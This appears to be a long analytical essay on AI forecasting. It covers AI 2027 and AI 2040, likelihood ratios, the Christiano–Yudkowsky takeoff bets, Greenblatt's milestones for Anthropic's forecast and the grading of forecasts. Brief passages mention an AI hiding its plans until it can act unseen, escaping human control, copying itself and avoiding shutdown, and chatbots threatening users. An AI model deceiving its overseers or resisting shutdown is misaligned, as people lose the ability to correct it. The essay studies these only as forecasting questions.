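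Their judgement still counts as evidence, because they had thought about AI for years and Kokotajlo had made good predictions before. But experienced forecasters' beliefs are a different kind of evidence from a trend that anyone can extend. One commenter who made this point said he would have been disappointed if he had taken the forecast for a simple extrapolation. Another thought the models were best understood as a check that the forecasters' views didn't clash with known trends. That check is easy to pass because many different curves fit the data.

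Lifland pointed out that the models had also changed their authors' minds. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in large part because of the timelines model. The website called the scenario a best guess, and the supplement showed three forecasts side by side, one with a median of 2032. But there was no prominent warning about how much depended on judgement. Lifland considered adding one but worried that some readers would then dismiss a forecast he found informative. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning.

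Lifland's defence of the story's detail is stronger. He and his co-authors knew that vague claims are more likely to be true, but he told AXRP that a concrete scenario gives other people somewhere to start, because they can say which events they expect and which they don't. Tversky and Kahneman describe the same trade-off. A forecast of 3% to 12% inflation is more likely to be right than one of 6% to 9%, but the narrower forecast can be more useful because a very wide range gives people almost no information.

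Lifland also said that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and that the authors had this advantage in mind. The defence is weaker on this point. An unlikely detail does no harm if readers use it to test their own views, but the experiments suggest that it can make the whole outcome seem more likely. The authors may knowingly make a scenario less likely by adding detail, but readers may not lower their estimate of its likelihood to match.

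### Forecasts that affect the future

Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, argues in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* that a prominent forecast helps shape the future it describes. Her objection to AI 2027 therefore applies even if its predictions are good. People who run AI companies and governments can read AI 2027 and act on it, whereas predictions about who would become pope had no effect on the result. If these leaders believe that a race is inevitable, each has a reason to race. Huang compares this to venture capital, where excitement about a company brings in money that then helps it win.

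Huang also thought the story left people little room to change its course. In it, the economy adopts AI almost automatically, and humanity's fate depends on a committee vote that could go six to four either way. A friend of hers who worked on AI safety found the scenario discouraging. Huang wanted the authors to identify the decisions that could have led elsewhere and say what they would recommend.

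By Huang's account, Kokotajlo replied that the authors didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted they would have that much influence. He said they planned to publish a positive vision later, which people would understand better once they knew where events were heading by default. He also preferred a broad public discussion to leaving it to a few powerful people. Huang thought he underrated his influence and should have published the recommendations at the same time. The recommendations came out fifteen months later as AI 2040.

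Her objection is about the consequences of publishing, so it gives no reason to think the forecast is wrong. It is also hard to say whether publishing a scenario makes it more or less likely. A warning can lead people to prevent what it describes, and AI 2027 was written in that hope. Neither side offers much evidence about what readers did. The worry is most serious for the parts of the scenario that depend on trust, such as whether the United States and China race. It matters much less for how hard it is to find better algorithms, which doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

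Forecasting what would happen under different choices can reduce the problem. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether any policy would change that number. They recommend asking how AI's path would differ under different investment or diplomatic decisions. AI 2027 does this once, at the vote, but by then the intelligence explosion is well under way.

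### The optimism of AI 2040

AI 2040 answers Huang's request for a path worth aiming at, but readers can't easily tell whether an event is in the story because the authors want it, expect it, or consider it the best compromise available. The AI Futures Project paid a part-time consultant to criticise drafts, then asked for the remaining objections in writing to accompany the launch. The consultant called the result an "optimistic forecast", somewhere between a prediction and a recommendation.

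The scenario's title is one example of how detail can mislead. In the scenario, the science of making AI safe matures in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and humanity hands over control in 2040. The consultant wanted a far slower handover, since most people could hardly understand and consent to such a change in two years. The authors might also prefer a slower handover if they thought it feasible, but the story doesn't make this clear. The consultant had advised them to remove every date after the international agreement, because the pace from then on should depend on how research goes and what citizens vote for.

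Writing such a plan also means deciding where to be optimistic. AI 2040 is optimistic that the United States and China can agree on a long delay, but it treats them as natural rivals who can't trust each other without verification. The consultant thought that fear of AI's effects at home would make both governments cautious well before superintelligence, and that treating a race as the default could help cause one. If so, a plan that began with domestic regulation might be easier to achieve than the one in the story.

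The consultant also thought the authors were too quick to expect a sharp takeoff, given that AI's test scores had risen much faster than its effects on the world. Kokotajlo was sympathetic to the other criticisms but rejected this one. He replied that companies' use of AI to speed up their own research is a real effect on the world, and probably the most important kind.

The plan's optimism isn't a fault in itself, because any recommendation has to assume that some people will cooperate. But it becomes misleading if readers take the plan's internal consistency as evidence that governments would follow it. A plan with a small chance of success can still be worth attempting if the alternatives are worse, so one commenter went too far in suspecting that its writers would themselves give the whole wish list too low a probability to make it worth considering. Still, comparing the plan with those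 alternatives requires a rough probability for each agreement it depends on, and an account of what happens if one fails.

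## Turning disagreements into predictions that can be checked

People who disagree about takeoff often expect much the same things to happen next year. An observation tests two views only if it was more probable on one than on the other. The likelihood ratio is the probability one view gave the observation divided by the probability a rival view gave it, and it determines how far the observation should change someone's mind:

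$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\text{likelihood ratio}.$$

Suppose someone gives a fast-takeoff view a 25% chance and a slow-takeoff view a 75% chance, which is odds of 1 to 3. Then an event occurs that had a 70% chance under the fast view and a 20% chance under the slow one. The event was 3.5 times as likely under the fast view, so the odds become 3.5 to 3, and the fast view rises to 54%. If the event's chances had been 60% and 50%, the ratio would have been only 1.2, and the fast view would have risen to 29%.

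| Chance on the fast view | Chance on the slow view | Fast view if the event happens | Fast view if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 54% | 11% |
| 60% | 50% | 29% | 21% |

It would take seven independent events like the one in the second row to provide as much evidence as the one in the first. In practice, such events are rarely independent. If seven test scores rise because one company released a good model, the seven increases are closer to one observation than to seven.

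Before a test, people should expect their confidence afterwards to be, on average, the same as it is now. In the first row, the event has a 32.5% chance of happening. Confidence would rise from 25% to 54% if it happened and fall to 11% if it didn't, and the average of those two figures, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 25%. If someone would become more confident whether or not the event happened, the event doesn't test their view.

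### From an analogy to dated steps

Historical analogies don't come with probabilities, so someone who thinks AI will spread like electricity can argue for years with someone who thinks it will accelerate growth as industry did, without finding anything to check. To turn the electricity analogy into a scenario, a writer has to decide which event in AI corresponds to the opening of Edison's first power station in 1882. If it is the release of ChatGPT in 2022, a delay of two to four decades puts the productivity gains between 2042 and 2062.

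The second analogy is harder to date. The Industrial Revolution took generations, and people who cite it don't usually mean that AI will take as long. They mean that a new feedback loop will raise the growth rate enormously, so the writer has to decide how fast the loop will run. Here is one possible translation of each analogy, with invented dates:

| Period | AI spreads like electricity | AI accelerates growth as industry did |
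|---|---|---|
| 2026–2030 | Companies give their staff AI tools but keep their old procedures. World output grows by about 3% a year, as usual. | AI takes over more and more research. World output still grows by about 3% a year. |
| 2030–2040 | New firms organise their work around AI and slowly displace older ones. Regulators approve uses one at a time. | AI designs chips, robots and factories, and robots build more of them. Growth passes 10% a year in the late 2030s. |
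| 2040–2060 | National statistics show the gains. Growth is about a percentage point higher for two decades. | World output doubles in four years, and later in one. |

The columns hardly differ before 2030. To find out where they part, the writer can list events and estimate how likely each would be if one analogy or the other were right. These probabilities are also invented:

| Event by the end of 2035 | Electricity | Industry | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
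|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most large companies use AI every week | 97% | 97% | 1 | 1 |
| AI writes most new software | 85% | 95% | 1.1 | 0.33 |
| A chip factory takes half as long to build as in 2025 | 10% | 40% | 4 | 0.67 |
| World output grows by over 7% in a year, other than in recovery from a slump | 2% | 20% | 10 | 0.82 |

Counts of AI users don't help settle the disagreement, although people often cite them. A year of 7% growth in world output would be strong evidence for the industrial comparison, but its absence would be only weak evidence against it, because such growth probably wouldn't come so soon even if the comparison were right. The time it takes to build a chip factory is a more useful measure because it could change years before world output does.

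The exercise also shows that the two sides disagree about whether AI's effects depend on people reorganising their work, as in the first column, or whether AI does much of the building and reorganising itself, as in the second. Defenders of either analogy who reject these dates can say which ones would be fair. Neither column covers research inside AI companies, which could speed up greatly by 2030 without contradicting either.

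### Christiano and Yudkowsky look for a bet

Christiano's 2018 definition of slow takeoff, which requires a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, was an attempt to make the disagreement checkable. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed it in writing that September, and Yudkowsky was happy to predict that no four-year doubling would come first, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as a one-year doubling.

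But he thought the definition misdescribed his view. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, rather than leap from 3% to 3,000%. Before then, he thought, obstacles outside AI would block most of its benefits. A vaccine designed in a day, for example, would still have to wait for regulators. World output would therefore stay on trend until an AI was capable enough to bypass the economy.

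Christiano expected weaker systems to transform the economy first, because a slightly worse AI should be nearly as useful as the best one. Yudkowsky replied that a precursor with 95% of the technology often has far less than 10% of the effect, as with chimpanzees and humans. In another conversation, joined by Cotra, they returned to historical comparisons. Christiano thought that AI would develop like computers, aeroplanes or solar panels, and that Yudkowsky was treating it like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky said the Wright brothers' first aeroplane would work just as well as an analogy. Christiano answered that aeroplanes had to get much better before they mattered, and that an industry grew up around making them as they improved.

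Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed even about past progress in Go, the game in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Christiano first estimated that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, was about six years ahead of the trend, then recalculated. Go programs had been gaining about 200 rating points a year, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. That was sixteen years of progress in about five, which put AlphaZero eleven years ahead. After allowing for better hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten years, just enough to count as a jump by AI Impacts' standard. He still thought big jumps were rare in technologies that many people were already investing in. Yudkowsky suspected that, with hindsight, people could usually find a metric that made progress look smooth.

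Christiano wanted a prediction that could be checked before the world ended. Yudkowsky named three things he thought more likely under Christiano's view than under his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training one model, and the four-year doubling. Christiano didn't expect the first, and expected the second only after people had faced the dangers of advanced AI.

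That left economic growth. In a comment on the 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, caused by automation rather than something like recovery from a pandemic. Four such years would raise output by at least 46%, so this was easier to reach than a doubling. But Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the end of the world was already near, and then the winnings would be of little use to him.

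### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did make a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which the best school-age mathematicians attempt six hard problems. The bet was on whether an AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 contest could win a gold medal in it under the contest's time limits. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. They staked only credit for forecasting, not money.

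Yudkowsky and Christiano had slightly different events in mind. They based the terms of their bet on the "IMO Grand Challenge", which required developers to release the AI's code before the contest. Yudkowsky thought this requirement was a foolish obstacle and predicted only that the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he wanted to settle the bet by whether an AI built before the contest could win gold.

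Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought an AI was unlikely to win gold, so the most probable result was also the least informative. If no AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 92 to 84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. If one did, the ratio would be 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano first suggested that, after an AI win, someone who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. A reader thought 1.05 times as much would be more reasonable, since neither man had spent long on the question, and Christiano largely agreed.

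He also wrote down how a gold would change his views. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. These changes would multiply the odds by 2 and about 2.3, respectively.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each reported solving five of the six problems, a gold-medal score. The prediction market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

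Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those four years. He counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases he counted problem 3. In 2024 Google's AlphaProof solved problem 6, but it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and no AI solved it. In 2025 neither company's AI solved problem 6. So by his rule, the 4% event did not happen. He had said in advance that a gold without the hardest problem would move his view in the same direction as an AI solving that problem would, but less far.

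The result is good evidence that he underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, but much weaker evidence about takeoff. He had called the bet a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. The bet had little bearing on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had been investing in AI that proves theorems. Someone who expected a slow takeoff could also consistently have given a gold medal a 30% chance, as at least one reader of the post did.

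The result also depended partly on luck in which problems were chosen. A reader who had helped run a similar contest pointed out in 2022 that in some years an AI could win gold without attempting the kind of problem that machines found hardest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the five problems AI solved in 2025 were of easy to medium difficulty and needed no new abilities. When the bet was settled, one commenter had "lost track" of what the two men disagreed about.

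### Milestones for Anthropic's forecast

Another way to test a forecast early is to work out what should happen along the way if it is right. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought the forecast had about a 6% chance of coming true. He tried to make it checkable in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025.

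He first had to decide what the forecast meant. He took "powerful AI" to mean AI that could do virtually all AI research without people, as well as most remote scientific and office work. If AI obviously can't do any of this by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. Anthropic's language ranged from "we expect" to "could", which he interpreted as a chance of about 50%.

Amodei had made one shorter-term prediction, that AI would be writing 90% of code by about September 2025. Greenblatt thought this was a poor test, because AI can write most of the code without making programmers much faster. At the time, Anthropic's employees said Claude sped them up by only 20% to 40%.

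He based better milestones on the takeoff in AI 2027, where something like powerful AI arrives around September 2027. He judged that the real world was about four months behind the scenario. For powerful AI to arrive by March 2027, the scenario's remaining 27 months had to fit into 17 real ones, so he shortened each stage to about 60% of its length.

| Date | What Anthropic's forecast would imply |
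|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI makes research engineers about 1.3 times as fast |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times as fast; AI usually succeeds at tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI usually succeeds at two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; AI usually succeeds at tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
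| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look roughly like the row for March 2026. In the comments on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he said he expected the length of tasks AI could do to double about every five and a half months. The timeline in the table required a doubling time of less than one month.

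Like Christiano, he said in advance what would change his mind. If AI met the June milestones, he would raise his chance of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%. He would go no higher because he thought AI that does all the engineering might arrive one to four years before AI that can do almost anything. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move his own dates slightly later, and he said Anthropic should admit its mistake.

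By April 2026 he had found a mistake of his own. He reported in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that AI could often complete software projects that would take people months, if it could easily test its own work and needed few new ideas. He had expected AI to manage tasks of this kind about four times as long as those in METR's tests, but they seemed to be about twenty times as long. On typical work inside AI companies, it managed tasks only a half or a third as long as METR's. He raised his chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

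This makes the June milestone ambiguous, since whether AI "usually succeeds at two-week tasks" depends on which tasks. The speed-up is also hard to judge. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would beat the June figure if it were real. Greenblatt wrote in April 2026 that such a gain would radically shorten his timelines, but Cunningham and colleagues doubt the reported figure.

The September milestone is clearer. OpenAI estimates that its own agents still fail at most research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so they are very far from usually succeeding at tasks that would take many months. OpenAI is a different company, but the gap is too wide for differences in definitions to explain.

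### Rival forecasts and shared ground

*AI 2027* invites readers who disagree to write down what they expect instead. Taylor Gordon Lunt, a programmer, did so in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025). He predicts that at the end of 2027 AI still won't be meaningfully improving itself or outperforming most AI researchers, and that Chinese spies won't have stolen a leading model. He thinks language models will plateau because they are bad at making new connections, though good at recall and step-by-step reasoning.

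Some of Lunt's predictions are excellent tests of the disagreement. In AI 2027, developers can make a game of 2025 quality in a month by July 2027, and Lunt predicts they won't be able to. His prediction that the market for AI companions will at least double is less useful, because someone who expects a takeoff might predict the same. He also predicts that AI won't produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident", an exception that would let him discount almost any breakthrough. And because he gives no probabilities, readers can't tell how much a wrong prediction should count against him.

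Lunt also objects that the takeoff forecast behind AI 2027 is guesswork. The forecasters listed four possibilities for the step from a superhuman programmer to a superhuman researcher, with chances of 15%, 25%, 30% and 30%. They estimated that people working without AI would need zero, two, five and five years respectively. Lunt suspects that anyone who knew very little would give each of four options a chance close to 25%. That may be right, but he says his own forecast rests on intuition too. A reader who disagrees with the 15% can at least change it and see how the forecast changes.

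Narayanan and Kapoor compared their expectations with those of the AI 2027 team in a joint statement published in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025. They agreed that most existing AI benchmarks would probably saturate soon, that AI might still fail at everyday tasks, and that AI might not match people across the board this decade. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Because both groups expect benchmarks to saturate, a perfect score on another exam would be a bad test of which group is right.

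The Forecasting Research Institute looked for tests more systematically. In a study published in 2024, it brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030, meaning questions whose answers would change the mind of at least one side.

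One of the best questions the two sides found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between their forecasts, or one percentage point out of twenty. Neither side moved much towards the other during the study.

This is less surprising given how odds work, since evidence ten times as likely on the worried view would raise a sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to only about 1.2%. The two groups were much closer about the long run, giving chances of 30% and 40% that AI would do humanity severe harm within a thousand years. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to have been about how soon AI could become that dangerous, which is partly a question about timelines and takeoff.

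### Scenario scrutiny

Written scenarios can test proposals as well as forecasts. Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project, call this "scenario scrutiny". Its purpose is to find the weak points in a single plan, whereas scenario planning explores many possible futures.

Writing a scenario can expose missing steps and bad historical analogies, and it can also show that a proposal has hardly any content. Someone might call for "democratic, multinational development" of advanced AI, which few people would oppose. To write a scenario about it, they have to specify which countries take part, who controls the computers and how the members settle a dispute. If they can't, the proposal relied mostly on the appeal of the word "democratic".

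A scenario can also show that a policy misses the main problem. Suppose that Congress makes AI companies legally liable for the harm they cause, and events then unfold as in AI 2027. OpenBrain has an AI that it doesn't trust, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. Liability might have prevented some reckless product launches earlier, but it does little to help OpenBrain choose between racing on and falling behind. A supporter could answer that the law is meant to prevent misuse by criminals, or that it is one measure among several. The AI Futures Project accepts both answers, then asks how likely the scenarios are in which the law does help, and how much the writer had to contrive events to produce one.

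The method's inventors acknowledge its drawbacks. A busy official can read a list of principles much faster than a story. Filling in the details may make writers more confident while they remain confused about the parts they skipped. Readers also can't tell which parts of a story are uncertain, since it would be awkward to write that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability".

### Disagreements that early tests can't settle

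Some views differ only about what happens once takeoff has begun. If Yudkowsky is right, economic growth will look normal almost until the end, so a decade of normal growth would fit his view at least as well as Christiano's. He also thought that an AI able to hide most of its plans would wait until it could hide all of them. On that view, people should expect to see no warning signs before a disaster. The view could still be true, but people can't learn much about whether it is by waiting.

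Other disagreements are about mechanisms that a sequence of events doesn't reveal. Under the feedback equation that Cunningham and colleagues use, two sets of parameters can produce the same history while people do the research, then lead to quite different takeoffs once AI does it. Two writers could therefore agree on every event up to 2028 and disagree only about what happens afterwards. An experiment would help them more than another scenario. For example, an AI company could measure how much its progress slows when the same researchers have half as many chips.

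Authors can also defend a failed forecast by saying that the part that went wrong was only an illustration, and sometimes this is true. When Yudkowsky sketched how AI might escape human control, he complained that people treat any such example as the foundation of his whole view, and think they have refuted him if they change one detail. By the conjunction rule, a long story will almost certainly contain errors, so a single error shouldn't discredit it. But if its author decides afterwards which details mattered, no outcome can count against it.

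Forecasters should say beforehand which steps their conclusions depend on, and how much each step's outcome would change their minds. Christiano and Greenblatt both did this for their own forecasts. In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. If the theft is meant only as an illustration, AI 2027 should say so before that date.

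## How the forecasts have fared so far

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in 2021, so nearly all of its dates have now passed. A reader graded 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025):

| Year | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

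The evaluation's totals for the last two columns, 8 and 6, are addition errors. The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. One would expect a decline in a story where each year builds on the last, but there are too few predictions to measure it.

Kokotajlo's scenario correctly predicted that huge numbers of people would talk to chatbots and that models would give better answers if they first reasoned at length. Astral Codex Ten calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years after he wrote it, and counts chip export controls, Diplomacy and propaganda among its misses. The scenario had the United States restricting chip exports to China in 2024 and an AI playing Diplomacy well in 2025, but both happened in 2022. Kokotajlo has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

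Daniel Kokotajlo told Collier, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that the scenario method he used in *What 2026 Looks Like* had worked better than he expected. It is hard to say how much credit the method deserves, because he gave no probabilities and nobody wrote a rival forecast in the same detail. He recalls that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the post seemed about right when it came out, so he may have recorded what a few well-informed people already expected, which was still useful to everyone else. People also discuss this scenario partly because it did well, so it is a biased sample of what the method produces.

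### AI 2027 after nine months

The AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). Its main measure was a pace multiplier, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario depicted. For example, AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real problems in open-source software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 of the 13 predicted points, so the pace multiplier was about 0.19.

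| Measure | AI 2027 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Length of coding tasks AI completes 80% of the time | A typical fast run of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times that pace |
| AI R&D uplift | Rising steadily | Far behind pace |
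| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace |

The result for task length depends on which forecast counts as the original. Progress was only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve that Lifland had drawn by hand and the authors had shared. The authors think their newer model would have put the pace between the two figures. They were also unsure about computing power. Their best guess was that no company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

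AI R&D uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, scored worst, with a pace of about 0.17. One critic thought this number mattered most, because the story's takeoff depends on it. But the score is misleading. After AI 2027 came out, METR published a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer to do their work when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it then realised it had overestimated uplift at the start of the story.

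Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the authors had thought uplift was 1.3 in April 2025 and would reach 1.5 by December, but it really went from 1.1 to 1.33. Uplift would have grown by 0.23, slightly more than the 0.2 they predicted. Yet it would have ended only 0.03 above their supposed starting point, which gives a pace of 0.03 divided by 0.2, or 0.15. The authors misjudged how useful AI was in early 2025 much more than how quickly it was becoming more useful.

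### One scenario, several grades

The headline figure was that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It came from averaging within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the kind of average. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, so equal counting lets that subject dominate the result.

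The authors preferred the category averages because they were less uncertain about the supply of computing power than about what AI could do with it. This is a good reason, and the averages also gave them a lower score than the alternative, so they can't have chosen this method to make themselves look better.

To turn a pace into a date, they stretch the time between the start of the story in April 2025 and the event:

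$$\text{new date}=2025.25+\frac{\text{date in the story}-2025.25}{\text{pace}}.$$

In the story, full automation of coding comes at about the start of 2027 and superintelligence at about the end. The authors calculated the dates for 65%, and their formula gives the others:

| Pace | Automated coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (lowest category average) | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% (headline) | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
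| 75% (mean of all predictions) | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 84% (median of all predictions) | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |

The choice of average therefore changes the forecast date for superintelligence by about a year and a half. The authors also expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future. When they used the AI Futures Model to allow for this, the forecast takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

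### When authors mark their own work

The authors also judged most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions to be on pace. They had more room to be generous here than with a pace multiplier, which at least starts from a number. They said AI's ability to help make biological weapons seemed on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels. A reader objected that the companies had acted as a precaution, with Anthropic saying only that it "could not rule out" the need for stronger protection. The authors also reprinted several paragraphs, already true in April 2025, about how companies train models, though they admitted these were easy predictions.

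The AI 2027 authors also reported misses. In their story, OpenBrain leads its competitors by three to nine months, but they estimated that the real leader was at most two months ahead. They had also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or insulted users without being asked to. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors listed this as only a possible counterexample because users had provoked some of the behaviour, and the prediction covered only unprovoked incidents.

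Readers found another miss in AI 2027, which gives the impression that a company will use its best model privately for months. One reader estimated that the public was getting new coding agents only about a month after the companies that built them. One of the authors agreed and said they had forgotten to mention it. The length of this delay matters for takeoff because a secret intelligence explosion requires a company to keep its best systems to itself.

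Outsiders who checked the same predictions disagreed about them. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), written in mid-July, about 13% of the way to the scenario's date for self-improving AI, concluded that AI agents were behind. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), written after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, found that the model soundly beat the scenario's August prediction for computer use, though about a month late, and scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified.

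That check also gave an 80% score for Claude Opus 4.1, which the authors credited with 74.5%. The difference probably comes from how many attempts a model gets at each problem. With the higher score, AI had gained eight of the predicted 13 points by August, a pace of 0.62 instead of 0.19. An independent grader has no stake in the forecast but still has to decide which scores to count.

Other forecasters have the same difficulty. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026), from an investor's annual survey of the field, scores ten one-year forecasts from 2025 as two hits, five partials and three misses. The scores are self-assigned, and the report advises readers to be suspicious of the partials. The success rate ranges from 20% if the partials count as misses to 70% if they count as hits.

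How much a pace below 1 counts against a forecaster depends on what that forecaster expected. In a comment on Lunt's sceptical predictions for 2027, one of AI 2027's authors said the scenario had been roughly his 80th percentile for how fast things would go, and that he agreed with most of Lunt's predictions in the median case. For him, a pace somewhat below 1 was the most likely result. Such a pace counts more against Kokotajlo's forecast, because his own dates were the closest to the scenario's.

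### Later dates, then earlier ones

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Newly tested models had continued the fast growth in task length seen since 2024, so both shortened their estimates of its doubling time from five and a half months, Kokotajlo to four and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

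In August the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward slightly again and regraded AI 2027, putting actual progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 65%, because the project also changed what it was grading. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping old predictions is sensible when the aim is to estimate the current pace. The project also began to grade uplift inside companies separately from uplift for the public.

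By then the largest error was about public concern. AI 2027 predicted that more people would come to see AI as important, but the authors' chosen survey showed no increase. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year earlier. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader replied that people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it, and that he trusted the survey more than their impression. One of the authors agreed that outsiders should prefer the survey if they had no other evidence. He also suggested leaving the category out, because public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. That would be right for estimating dates, but it would leave a real error out of the scenario's record.

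The scenario's section for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", did badly too. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a high priority, but the authors saw no sign that this had happened. They judged that the story was "basically right" to put Chinese models about six months behind. That judgment isn't very strict, because the post supports it with a measured gap of about seven months in the version on their blog and about four in the version on the forum Less Wrong.

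For the new dates, the AI Futures Project relied less on task length and more on coding uplift. In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's medians were that AI currently made programmers twice as fast, that this excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The time remaining is then

$$5\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}\approx 21\text{ months},$$

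which gives the spring of 2028. If current uplift is really 1.2, the top of the range METR found in a later study, the date moves to the spring of 2029. With the fourfold speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff, it is the autumn of 2027. A reader also questioned whether any speed-up shows that a company could do without programmers, since AI might make people enormously faster and still be useless without them.

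Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolations from task length, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. AI 2027, slowed to 75% of its original pace, also puts automated coding in mid-2027, so he moved his date one month earlier. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent measurements would be, because he chose the settings for the three extrapolations and co-wrote the scenario. The team admitted that they might have unconsciously favoured settings that confirmed their views, though they had tried to choose them before looking at the results.

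Lifland noted that the model behind AI 2027 had given December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone, and that he had moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate, but he is judging by a newer forecast rather than an observed event.

Since August the team's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, some of the forecasters allowed for governments slowing AI down and others didn't. The change makes their dates easier to compare but harder to score. If governments or companies restrict AI and there is no automated coder by the end of 2030, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

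### Forecasters who wrote no story

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest began a survey asking people to forecast AI's progress during 2025. Working with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 participants. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they weren't a sample of experts in general.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
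|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
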